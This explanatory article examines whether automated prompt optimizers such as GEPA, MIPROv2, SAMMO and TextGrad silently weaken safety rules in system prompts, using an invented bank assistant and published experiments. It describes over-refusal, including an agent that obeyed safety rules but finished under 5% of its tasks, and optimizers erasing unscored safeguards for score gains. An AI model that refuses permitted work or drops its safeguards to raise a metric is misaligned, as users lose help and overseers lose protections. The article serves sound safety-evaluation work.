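# Checking that automated prompt optimizers preserve safety constraints

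## Prompts, safety constraints and what it means to preserve them

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and companies that build products on one steer it largely through written instructions. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user input. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 vendors. The prompts specify the assistant's identity, its tools, the format of its answers and when it must refuse or hand over to a person. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words.

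A prompt optimizer is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best on a task. The score is called the target metric, and it is typically the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. Usually, one model, the task model, runs under the prompt, and another, the proposer model, writes new versions of it. The developer supplies a seed prompt, p, and gets back an optimized prompt, p'.

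Most prompts include constraints that the metric doesn't cover. These are rules about what the model must or must not say or do. Han and Kim (2026) observe in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* that the metric typically scores one requirement, most often correctness, while the optimizer may rewrite the whole prompt. A constraint can therefore weaken or disappear without lowering the score.

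Developers put safety rules in prompts because the company that trained the model cannot know their business. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids its customer-service assistant to discuss the weather. The rule looks odd out of context, but the airline probably wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice on delays. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation, so explicit rules make its behaviour more predictable.

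Models also follow a rule more often when the prompt states it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and measured how often models met each one with and without the sentence stating it. Leaving the sentence out lowered compliance by 22.6 points on average. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now out of date, and newer ones may meet more unstated requirements. But the models did worst on unstated requirements that were conditional, meaning they apply only in certain situations, and many safety rules are conditional.

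Such rules take up little of the text. Patsakis and colleagues used a rough automatic classification, which assigned about 5% of the words in their collection to safety policy and 58% to tools and procedures. They also point out that one sentence can be decisive, which is why a rewrite that leaves most of a prompt intact can still do damage.

### A bank's help assistant

Suppose a bank runs a help assistant that answers from the bank's documents and can start transfers. The target metric is the share of 200 customer questions that the assistant answers correctly. The table shows the five rules in the assistant's system prompt beside an invented example of a rewrite that an optimizer could return.

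| Rule | Seed prompt p | Optimized prompt p' |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Refuse to say which shares to buy and refer the customer to an adviser. | Avoid detailed investment advice unless asked directly. |
| R2 | Start no transfer above 500 euros until the customer has confirmed the amount and the payee. | Confirm large transfers. |
| R3 | Say so when the documents hold no answer. | Say so when the documents hold no answer. *New line elsewhere:* Always give a definite answer. |
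| R4 | Add to any quoted interest rate that it may change. | *(absent)* |
| R5 | Use at most 120 words. | Use at most 120 words. |

Each change could plausibly raise the score, or at least would not lower it. If a few of the 200 questions touch on investments, a refusal probably counts as a wrong answer. A guess is sometimes right, whereas "the documents do not cover this" may earn nothing. Dropping the caveat about interest rates leaves more words for the rest of the answer under the 120-word limit. If none of the questions involves a transfer, R2 does not affect the score, so shortening it would not lead the optimizer to reject a version.

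### Wording, meaning and behaviour

"The rewrite preserved R1" could mean that it kept the sentence, the requirement the sentence expresses, or the assistant's behavior when a customer wants a share tip.

Preserving the wording means that the constraint's sentence is still in the rewritten prompt, which a text search can check. R3 and R5 pass this test. It is the simplest form of retention, which means that a reader can still find the constraint after the rewrite.

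Preserving the meaning means that the new prompt still expresses the same requirement. R1 fails because customers who want a share tip generally ask for one directly, so the exception covers most of the cases the rule was meant to prevent. It also drops the referral to an adviser. R2 has lost the 500-euro threshold, the two things the customer must confirm, and the requirement to confirm before the transfer starts. Under the new wording, an assistant that starts the transfer and then asks about it has arguably "confirmed" it. R3 is harder to judge. Its own sentence still means the same thing, but the new line contradicts it in exactly the situation it was written for, so a reviewer has to read the rest of the prompt to judge what a constraint means.

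Preserving the behaviour, or compliance, means that the task model's outputs still obey the constraint. Compliance can change even if the constraint's wording and meaning do not, and vice versa.

An optimized prompt can keep a requirement's wording even as the model breaks the requirement more often. In Han and Kim's experiments with three optimizers, the optimized prompt still contained the requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases, but in 27 of those 61 the model broke the requirement more often than before. Much of that damage came from long replies that hit an output limit before reaching the answer, so it is weak evidence about the effect of contradictory rules. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) is more relevant to the contradiction in R3. It took questions that models had declined and asked them again with an instruction to always provide an answer. Most models then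 rarely refused. Those prompts pushed the models only toward answering, while the bank's would contain both sentences, so the result makes the loss of R3 likely but doesn't establish it.

A model may also meet a requirement that its prompt doesn't state. Yang and colleagues found that in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. So even after R4 is removed, the bank's assistant might still warn that interest rates change. Yang and colleagues also built an optimizer that omits requirements when stating them doesn't help. It shortened prompts by more than 40% and raised average compliance by 3.8%. A missing sentence is therefore weak evidence of immediate harm, but better evidence that compliance is fragile. When a model's developer released an update, compliance with unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% as compliance with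 stated ones.

Even a faithful paraphrase can change what a model does. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of a policy that told coding agents to put a marker comment in every function they added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% of sessions when the policy began with "if" and in 78% when it was a direct command. Claude Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17% when the policy began with "never" to 72% when it was a direct command. The experiment used one sentence per style and one harmless policy, so the figures may not apply to refusal rules.

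Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same thing in prompts for LLM judges, which are language models that grade a text or an output. They reworded each grading prompt four times, and human annotators rated the versions as largely asking for the same task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement with themselves was 0.89 when the prompt stayed fixed, but averaged between 0.26 and 0.69 across the rewordings, depending on the task. Agreement for people who graded under the same rewordings stayed at 0.80.

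### The violation rate

Customers meet the assistant's behaviour and never see its prompt, so a definition of preservation should rest on behaviour. Write v(c, p, M, D) for the violation rate of constraint c under prompt p, with task model M and input distribution D:

v(c, p, M, D) = the probability that y breaks c, when x is an input drawn from D and y is the output of M on x under p.

The probability covers both the choice of input and the randomness in the model's output. For R2, the input x must be a whole conversation, because a single message cannot show whether the customer confirmed anything.

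A rewrite preserves c within a margin e if

v(c, p', M, D) ≤ v(c, p, M, D) + e.

If the assistant gives share tips in 2% of relevant conversations under p, and the bank sets e at 1 percentage point for R1, then p' passes if its rate is at most 3%. The margin can differ by rule. A bank might accept a margin of 5 points on the word limit but want one very close to zero on transfers.

M belongs in the definition because a prompt's output depends on the model that interprets it (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025, *PromptPex*). In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) put an environmental regulation into the system prompt of a procurement assistant and offered it certified vendors at nearly twice the price of uncertified ones. When the prompt stated that the regulation "requires" certified vendors, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Flash both chose one every time. When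 it stated only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, Qwen still complied every time, but Gemini complied in only 40% of trials. The second wording omits what the regulation demands, so it is more a weakening than a paraphrase, much like the change from R2 to "confirm large transfers". Whether such a weakening does harm depends on the model, so a bank that has checked p' on one model still knows little about its effect on another.

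The choice of D can hide a violation. Suppose one in a hundred of the bank's conversations involves a transfer above 500 euros, and under p' the assistant breaks R2 in every such conversation. The violation rate over all the bank's traffic is still only 1%, which passes with a margin of 2 points. For a conditional rule, D should therefore contain only inputs to which the rule applies, and the 200 scored questions will rarely include enough of them.

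The definition is relative because it judges p' against p. An alternative is to set an absolute limit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for prompts that decide which messages a filter lets through. It maximizes the utility U(p), roughly the share of harmless traffic that gets through, while keeping the risk R(p) no greater than a level α that the user chooses. An absolute limit matters most when the seed prompt is already bad. In one task in Han and Kim's study, the seed prompt broke a strict formatting rule on more than 90% of outputs. An optimizer had almost no room to make things worse, so a relative test would have passed nearly any prompt. A bank could sensibly require both that the new prompt be no worse than the old one and that its risk stay at or below a fixed limit.

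### Why equivalence is the wrong goal

A developer runs an optimizer to change the assistant's behaviour, and a test that required p' to be equivalent to p would reject every rewrite that did so. If the assistant behaved identically under both prompts, it would give the same answers to the 200 questions and get the same score.

Compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run, raise a milder form of the problem. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, calls exact equivalence "too strong" even there. The C language, for example, leaves open the order in which a program evaluates some expressions, and a compiler may pick one. The usual requirement is refinement, which means that the new version does only what the old one allowed but need not do everything it allowed. Leroy also describes a looser relation, in which the new program only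 has to meet the same specification. If the specification is to print a prime number and the source program prints 7, a compiled program that prints 11 still meets it.

That looser relation suits prompts better. A newly correct answer differs from the assistant's old one, so a comparison with old outputs would count every improvement as a fault. Under p', the assistant may change its replies as long as they stay within the range that the rules in p allow. No prompt gets a model to obey perfectly, so the requirement uses a violation rate and a margin e to set a standard that a real assistant can meet.

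The relation has to hold for each constraint separately. In a single pooled compliance score, better adherence to the word limit could offset unconfirmed transfers. *CAPO* (2026), which introduces an optimizer that uses a separate threshold for each requirement, reports that most automatic optimizers do not let users enforce such thresholds.

For compilers, Leroy notes that the guarantee depends on the specification, so changing the specification can mean redoing the work. For prompts, somebody has to list the constraints first, and a test of this kind does not protect any rule left off the list. Sharma and colleagues built a tool in which a language model reads a prompt and extracts a set of independent, checkable rules about its output. R5 is easy to express as such a rule, but an instruction such as "be tactful with customers in debt" is not. A prompt's rules may also conflict before any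 optimizer changes them. Patsakis and colleagues found language about both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of their 407 prompts, though they caution that this does not prove a contradiction.

A one-way relation also fails to catch the opposite error, a prompt that makes the assistant too restrictive. Suppose the bank's assistant answered every message with "The documents hold no answer to this; please speak to an adviser." It would obey all five rules and be useless. Leroy makes the same point about a compiler that rejects every program and so never produces wrong code. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) reports that language models asked to revise safety rules tended to err in this direction, tightening limits and adding restrictions without good grounds. The loss of usefulness can be extreme. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do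 Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent running on Gemini-3.7-Flash reached 100% safety adherence but completed only 4.7% of its tasks in a test condition that fully inverted the feedback from a safety guardrail.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, therefore needs its own measurement. Askell and Carlsmith likewise say that, for Claude in general, unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe". The simplest method is to treat "answer harmless questions" as another constraint and measure how often it is violated on harmless questions, such as how a share differs from a bond, that are close to the forbidden ones.

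### Counting what changed

A tester runs the same items under p and p' and compares the results item by item. Following Han and Kim, a new violation is an item on which the model obeys the constraint under p but breaks it under p'. A repair is the reverse. Net regression is the number of new violations minus the number of repairs, divided by the number of items. The counts below are invented, with 100 relevant items for each constraint.

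| Constraint | Broken under p | New violations | Repairs | Broken under p' | Net regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, share tips | 4 | 31 | 1 | 34 | +30% |
| R2, transfers | 1 | 22 | 0 | 23 | +22% |
| R3, no answer in the documents | 12 | 47 | 2 | 57 | +45% |
| R4, interest-rate caveat | 6 | 38 | 3 | 41 | +35% |
| R5, word limit | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0% |
| Harmless questions (over-refusal) | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 | −6% |

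Net regression is the measured violation rate under p' minus the measured rate under p. On these items, preservation within a margin e means a net regression of at most e. With e at 5 points, R1 to R4 fail and R5 passes. R4 fails by less than its deletion might suggest because, in this invented case, the model still adds the caveat on 59 of 100 items without the instruction.

The R5 row shows why the separate counts are worth keeping. Its net regression is zero, yet eight replies that used to fit the word limit no longer do. That hardly matters for a word limit, but it would for R2, because a customer whose money went to the wrong payee isn't helped by a fix in someone else's conversation. Some of the eight changes may also be unrelated to the rewrite, since a model that chooses its words partly at random can follow a rule on one run and break it on the next with the same prompt. The tester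 can estimate this noise floor by running p twice. Han and Kim did so with the randomness set to its minimum and found new violations on at most 0.7% of items.

The rewrite reduced the number of harmless questions the assistant refused from ten under p to four under p' (last row). Loosening R1 probably caused both this improvement and the 31 new violations in the first row, because the assistant now refuses fewer questions about investments, including ones it should refuse.

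## How optimizers rewrite prompts and where a constraint can be lost

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) points out that most prompt optimizers implicitly treat every part of the prompt as open to editing. They can therefore change the bank's rule on transfers as freely as a remark about tone. The rule can disappear because the proposer model leaves it out of a new version, or because versions without it score higher.

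Designs differ in what the proposer sees, what it may change and what decides whether a version survives.

### SAMMO

*Symbolic Prompt Program Search* (Schnabel and Neville, 2024) introduced SAMMO, an optimizer for prompt programs, which are systems of one or more prompts joined by code. SAMMO represents the program as a graph. Each node is a function, which might insert a paragraph of instructions, format the customer's question or call the model. An edge means that one function calls another. In the bank's program, R1 to R5 might form one section of the graph, and the instructions for searching documents might form another.

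SAMMO edits this graph with mutation operators. Some rewrite text by paraphrasing it, shortening it to a set number of words, turning it into bullet points, removing stop words such as "the" and "of", or writing new instructions from examples. Others change the format of a section or reduce the number of worked examples. Two change the structure by dropping a section or repeating one elsewhere. In each round, SAMMO picks some current candidates, finds which operators can apply to each, applies a sample of those operators, scores the results on the training questions and prunes the pool. Schnabel and Neville typically used 100 training examples and 48 candidate evaluations.

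The proposer's model needs only a section's text to paraphrase it, and dropping a section takes no model. The paraphrase operator is supposed to keep the meaning, but the search doesn't separately check that it does. Removing stop words is riskier because many standard lists include "no" and "not". R2 could become "Start transfer 500 euros customer confirmed amount payee", which no longer forbids anything.

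A developer can also use SAMMO to compress a prompt. SAMMO then minimizes cost, measured as input tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) plus twice the output tokens, while keeping accuracy within 0.02 of the original prompt's. Any sentence that does not affect accuracy only adds to the cost. R4 is especially at risk of removal because it adds tokens to both the prompt and every reply that carries the caveat.

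### MIPROv2

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO. Developers now mostly use its successor, MIPROv2, which first collects demonstrations, or worked examples to place in the prompt, by running training questions through the program and keeping the runs whose output scores above a threshold. A proposer model then writes candidate instructions for each prompt in the program. Its input can include a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some demonstrations, and earlier instructions with their scores.

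The last stage searches over combinations of instructions and demonstrations. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran MIPROv2 with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations, which gives 324 combinations for a program with one prompt and over 100,000 for a program with two. MIPROv2 can't test them all, so it fits a statistical model that predicts a combination's score from those already tried. It tests promising combinations on small batches of questions, periodically scores the best of them on a full set, and returns the one with the highest full score.

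A rule can be lost when the proposer writes the candidate instructions. The later search cannot restore the rule, because it only chooses among existing texts. If none of the 18 instructions states R2, neither does any combination that uses them.

Demonstrations can also undermine a constraint. If the metric checks only whether the assistant quoted the correct interest rate, a reply with the correct rate and no caveat can be used as a demonstration. The prompt then shows the model a violation of R4 as an example to follow. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that optimizing demonstrations alone beat optimizing instructions alone on all but one of the tasks where they compared the two. The exception had conditional rules about the form of the answer, which a few examples could not convey. They also found that their optimizers could not infer all of a task's rules without a seed prompt that stated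 them, so demonstrations probably won't restore a conditional rule like R2 once the instruction has lost it. Their task model was Llama-3-8B, a small, old model, and Agrawal and colleagues later got better results from instructions alone than from MIPROv2's mix of instructions and examples.

### GEPA

Agrawal and colleagues' own optimizer, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), keeps a pool of candidates and repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget:

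1. It picks a candidate from the pool and one of that candidate's prompts, taking the prompts in rotation.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch of training questions, three by default, and records the model's reasoning, tool calls, answers and scores, with any written feedback.
3. A proposer model reads the current instruction and these records, and writes a new instruction in full.
4. If the new version scores higher than the old one on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise GEPA discards it.

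At the end GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA chooses from a Pareto front. For each validation question, it records the best score so far and which candidates reached it. It removes a candidate if another is best on all the same questions and more, then draws from the rest at random, favouring those that are best on more questions. A prompt with a mediocre average score can remain a candidate because it alone gets question 17 right. This preserves a variety of strategies for scoring well, but it does not protect a rule like R2 if no question tests it.

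The standard request to the proposer asks for a detailed description of the task, domain-specific facts, and any strategy that seems to generalize, but it doesn't ask the proposer to keep existing rules. The proposer may also get very little feedback. According to the documentation of DSPy, an open-source framework for prompt programs that includes GEPA, if the developer's metric returns only a number, the only feedback the proposer gets is a sentence stating that number.

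The line "Always give a definite answer" could enter the bank's prompt this way. If the metric marks an abstention under R3 as wrong, the proposer receives the reply and its score of zero, and could reasonably infer that the assistant should have answered.

GEPA has produced similarly blunt instructions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a GEPA run on mathematics problems in which the final prompt included an instruction to give only the boxed answer. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, but in the bank's prompt an instruction to give only the answer would conflict with R4 even if R4's own sentence stayed in place.

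GEPA can also combine two candidates that share an ancestor, which is called crossover. For each prompt in the program, if only one candidate has changed the text since the ancestor, the combined program takes the changed text. If both have changed it, the combined program takes the text from the candidate with the higher score. For example, if the bank has a separate prompt for transfers, and one candidate has rewritten it without R2 while the other has left it unchanged, the combined program gets the version without R2. DSPy turns crossover on by default and allows up to five combinations per run.

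### TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimizer modelled on how neural networks are trained. Training works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how to adjust each number inside the network. TextGrad also works backwards from the output, but it passes back written criticism instead of numbers.

For a program with one prompt, the task model first answers a question and an evaluator assesses the answer. A language model then reads the assessment and criticizes the answer. A further call takes the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and explains how to improve the prompt. Finally, a model receives the prompt with the accumulated criticisms and produces a new version that incorporates them. If a prompt feeds several later steps, TextGrad gathers criticism from each of them:

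criticism of v = the collected criticisms of v from every step w that uses v, each written in light of the criticism of w.

In TextGrad's experiments on prompts, each run had 12 rounds of three questions, so the optimizer received at most 36 examples. After each round, TextGrad kept the new prompt only if it did better on a validation set.

The rewriting model may change any part of the prompt, but the criticism focuses it on whatever lowered the score. In one of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' examples, an instruction changed even though nobody had criticized it. The seed prompt for a counting task required the answer on the last line, in a fixed format. The optimized prompt kept the format but replaced the last-line requirement with a request that the answer be "clearly indicated". Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The change was harmless there because the metric could still find the answer,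 but it would break any software that reads only the last line.

### Designs from 2026

Researchers still compared new optimizers with GEPA in November 2026, but several newer designs edit the prompt differently. SkillOpt makes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements in one document at each step, and keeps them only if the score strictly improves. *Skill Issue* (2026) contrasts this with GEPA, which rewrites the whole instruction freely. Limiting the edits should reduce accidental losses because each step leaves most sentences unchanged, but SkillOpt can still keep a deletion that raises the score.

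Other designs use an agent to run the search. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReAPO, in which one agent inspects failures, edits the prompts, reruns the evaluation and accepts or reverts its edit. ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most of six public benchmarks with far fewer evaluation runs. But its acceptance rule is looser, since it accepts an edit that ties with the best score so far and may accept a small drop that looks like noise. If no training question involves a transfer, an edit that only deletes R2 would tie and pass. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), a coding agent analyses a fixed set of records and writes the new prompt in one pass, without a separate validation set. This raised scores by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA. Rewriting the prompt only once gives the agent fewer chances to drop a rule,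 but no later round tests the result.

Some researchers have changed what goes into the rewriting step. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) adds an agent that filters out training tasks with unreliable signals. That could help R3 if the agent detects that the metric is marking correct abstentions as failures, or hurt R2 if it discards the few conversations about transfers. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces VISTA, which states a labelled hypothesis about what went wrong before the prompt is rewritten. The paper responds to failures such as a run in which GEPA started from a defective seed prompt and lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. The labels should also make it easier to find the step where a rule disappeared.

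SPLICE, by Acharya and colleagues, lets a developer mark sections of the prompt that the optimizer cannot edit. It is the only one of the 13 optimizers in their main comparison that fully supports this, though TextGrad partly does.

### Where a rule can go

The table lists the changes that can remove or defeat a constraint, with invented examples from the bank. The last column shows whether a text search of the whole program would still find the rule's original sentence.

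| Change | Typical source | Example | Sentence still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Any rewrite of a section | R2 becomes "Make sure the customer confirms transfers above 500 euros", which no longer says when | No |
| Merging two rules | A full rewrite, as in GEPA or TextGrad | R1 and R3 become "If you cannot help, refer the customer to an adviser" | No |
| Shortening | SAMMO's compression, or a clean-up after optimization | R4 goes, to save tokens | No |
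| Crossover | GEPA's combination of two candidates | A transfer prompt without R2 replaces one that had it | No |
| Contradictory instruction | Criticism or feedback about low scores | "Reply with the rate only" appears beside R4 | Yes |
| Example that breaks the rule | MIPROv2's demonstrations | A correct answer of 180 words appears beside R5 | Yes |
| Move to another node | Edits to the program's graph | R2 ends up in the prompt that searches documents | Yes |

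The merged rule in the second row no longer covers the case that R1 was written for, even though it looks like good editing. It applies "if you cannot help", but the assistant *can* name a share to buy.

Shortening often happens after the main search, because optimizers tend to lengthen prompts (up to 14.7 times, according to a study Han and Kim cite). In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a method shortens GEPA's prompts and returns the versions with the best trade-off between length and score. This shortening affects unscored rules in the same way as SAMMO's compression.

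Moving a rule to another prompt can defeat it because a prompt governs only its own model call. SAMMO can effectively move a section by repeating it elsewhere and later dropping the original. A rule can also be defeated without being moved if the program around it changes. For example, if one prompt drafts the reply and another trims it to 120 words, the first can add R4's caveat and the second can cut it.

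### Drift and selection

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) uses two terms from population genetics for the ways an optimizer loses a safeguard. In drift, the loss makes almost no difference to the score, so the version without the safeguard survives or disappears by chance. In selection, the loss raises the score, so the optimizer favours that version.

An illustrative calculation shows how drift adds up. Suppose each accepted rewrite drops a given sentence with probability 0.03, independently of the others. The sentence survives 20 rewrites with probability

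0.97^20 ≈ 0.54.

All five of the bank's rules survive with probability 0.97^100, or about 0.05. The rate of 0.03 is invented, and 20 accepted rewrites is a lot for a single run. In the search histories that Acharya and colleagues describe, the best prompts were only about three to six steps from the seed. After six steps, the sentence would survive with probability 0.83. Twenty rewrites is more realistic for a bank that reoptimizes the same prompt every few months.

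Selection can remove a constraint in a single step. In a second illustrative calculation, R3 makes the assistant abstain on 6 of the 200 questions, and a guess would have scored on all 6. A prompt that drops R3 but is otherwise no better then gains 6/200, or 3 percentage points, which would raise a seed prompt's score of 70% to 73%.

Whether an optimizer notices a gain of that size depends on how many questions it scores. So and colleagues approximate the probability that a gate (a check that a candidate must pass before the optimizer keeps it) accepts a version as

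Φ(z), with z = g√n / σ.

Here g is the true gain per question, n is the number of questions in the batch, σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score on a single question, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A stricter gate accepts only gains that are statistically significant at the 5% level, which changes the probability to Φ(z − 1.645). The next table applies both formulas to the bank, with g = 0.03 for the loss of R3. It assumes σ = 0.4, which is roughly the value if 16% of answers change between right and wrong from one version to the next.

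| Questions scored | No effect on score, plain gate | No effect on score, significance gate | Loss of R3, plain gate | Loss of R3, significance gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 5% | 68% | 12% |
| 200 | 50% | 5% | 86% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 99% | 77% |

The plain gate's true figures would be somewhat lower because it rejects ties. The significance gate blocks most drift at any batch size, but it gets weaker against selection as the batch grows. A larger batch detects a real gain more reliably, and the 3 points are a real gain under the bank's metric. A bank that collects more test questions to be careful would therefore make the loss of R3 more likely. Experiments by So and colleagues showed this pattern. In a stress test by Acharya and colleagues, the optimizers removed the clause that lowered their scores and kept the others.

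Drift and selection also need different remedies. Comparing several runs of the optimizer could reveal sentences lost to drift, because each run would probably lose different ones. Selection would remove R3 in every run, so the comparison wouldn't reveal that loss.

### Putting the constraint into the score or the feedback

The bank can reward keeping R3, rather than dropping it, by changing how it scores those six questions. If it marks an abstention right when the documents hold no answer, and marks a guess wrong even when the guess is correct, a prompt that drops R3 and guesses on all six loses 3 points instead of gaining 3.

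Another option is to add compliance to the score with a weight w:

score = accuracy + w × (share of relevant items on which the assistant obeys R3).

In the earlier invented counts for the bank, violations of R3 rose by 45 percentage points under the optimized prompt. With a 3-point gain in accuracy, losing R3 lowers the total whenever the weight w is greater than 3/45, or about 0.07. But a weighted sum still allows accuracy gains to offset violations. At w = 1, a rewrite that adds 5 points of accuracy and 4 points of violations raises the total, which would be unacceptable for a rule like R2.

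GEPA's results on a privacy task show that an optimizer can expand a constraint it might otherwise trim when the metric scores that constraint. The task was to turn a user's private query into a request for an outside model without leaking personal information. The metric combined response quality with a measure of leakage, and the feedback reported the two separately. GEPA expanded the two-sentence seed prompt into detailed rules about removing names, dates, locations and web addresses, and the combined test score rose from 78.57 to 94.47 with GPT-4.1 mini.

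In GEPA, written feedback influences what the proposer writes, but only the score determines which versions are kept. If the bank adds "this reply broke R3" to the feedback without changing the metric, the proposer will probably write more prompts that keep R3, but those prompts will still lose to versions that guess. If the bank changes only the metric, versions that keep R3 will be selected, but the proposer has to infer from scores alone why the others failed. DSPy's documentation recommends splitting the score into separate objectives, including safety, and reporting errors in words, which addresses both how prompts are written and how they are selected.

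A developer can also instruct the proposer on how to rewrite the prompt. *TRAP* (2026), a study of whether agents disclose private data under attack, combined a privacy score with written rules for TextGrad. One rule required the optimizer to keep explicit privacy directives and not turn them into vague principles. Another banned softening clauses such as "unless explicitly required", which is close to the "unless asked directly" that ruined R1. Such instructions are easy to add, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that models follow them less reliably as their number grows. The instructions also don't change what the score rewards. In Acharya and colleagues' stress test, an instruction not to edit the protected text did not preserve the clause that lowered the reward.

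## Experiments on what optimizers do to constraints

An optimizer's effect on a constraint should depend on how the score accounts for that constraint. Researchers have tested scores that leave out the constraint, scores that measure it, and scores that reward breaking it.

### A preregistered test with unscored constraints

Han and Kim ran the most careful test of optimizing for a score that leaves constraints out. They preregistered it, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. They ran each of three optimizers (GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad) three times on each of three public benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several paragraphs, SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model and Claude Sonnet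 5.5 was the proposer. Further runs tested two simple gates, neither of which met the preregistered criterion. All the runs together produced 33,089 test outputs.

On the two question-answering benchmarks, the seed prompt described the task briefly and then stated its requirements, one sentence each:

- Reply with a single JSON object and nothing else. (JSON is a text format that other software can read.)
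- Cite only paragraph titles that appear in the input (HotpotQA only).
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the context doesn't contain enough information.
- Keep the answer to 20 words.

The optimizers' only feedback was how often the answer exactly matched the correct one. Ordinary code checked the requirements, so the results don't depend on an LLM judge.

Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 21 to 34 points, and violations rose with it. Net regression on citations was 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. Compliance with the rule on unanswerable questions, which is close to the bank's R3, seemed to fall sharply. Han and Kim had removed the supporting paragraphs from a third of the test questions, so the correct response to those was to abstain. The model abstained on 89.3% of them under the seed prompt and 22.2% under MIPROv2's prompts.

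However, violations of the different requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which made Han and Kim suspect a common cause. They found that the optimized prompts got the model to reason in writing before it produced the JSON object, and many replies hit the experiment's 200-token limit before the object appeared. The preregistered rules counted a reply without a readable object as a violation of every content requirement, so one cut-off reply could add a violation to several counts. Unreadable replies accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations, and every unreadable reply was exactly 200 tokens long.

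Han and Kim then reran the seed prompt and the nine optimized HotpotQA prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else.

| HotpotQA | Cap (tokens) | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
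| No readable answer | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression, citations | 200 | – | +22.3% | +41.6% | +10.7% |
| Net regression, citations | 1,024 | – | −3.6% | −3.3% | −2.2% |
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

With the larger cap, net regression on citations, abstention and answer length never exceeded half a point, and accuracy was higher still. So the optimized prompts had made the model reach the smaller cap before it got to the answer, rather than making it worse at abstaining.

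Compliance with the format rule did fall. Even with room to finish, the model put reasoning before the JSON object in 26% to 62% of replies, depending on the optimizer, compared with 2.7% under the seed prompt, although the instruction to output only the object was still there. Replies under the seed prompt also often broke the rule, but mostly by adding formatting marks around the object, which software can strip. A program that expects only the object would fail on a page of reasoning.

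A study that reuses this design for refusal rules would need to decide how to count unfinished replies. Han and Kim counted them as violations because the required content was missing. That would be wrong for a prohibition such as R1, because a reply that stops before it names a share has not given a share tip. Cutting replies off might even lower R1's measured violation rate. It would lead to more violations of R4 if the assistant puts the caveat about interest rates at the end, since a cut-off reply would then quote the rate without the caveat.

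The choice of denominator also affects how large a regression appears. Han and Kim divided by all 450 HotpotQA questions, although the abstention rule applied to only 150 of them. They therefore reported a net regression of 22.4 points for MIPROv2 under the small cap, even though abstention on those 150 questions fell by 67 points.

Missing text did not explain the regressions, since nearly all the key phrases survived. But Han and Kim checked for each phrase with a text match, which doesn't detect weaker wording around it. If the key phrase for R2 were "transfers", then "Confirm large transfers" would still pass.

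On SQuAD 2.0, every reply contained a readable answer, and the optimizers raised accuracy from 35% to between 72% and 78% while slightly reducing violations of the abstention rule. IFEval added little because the seed prompt already scored 90.8% and the optimizers could not improve on it.

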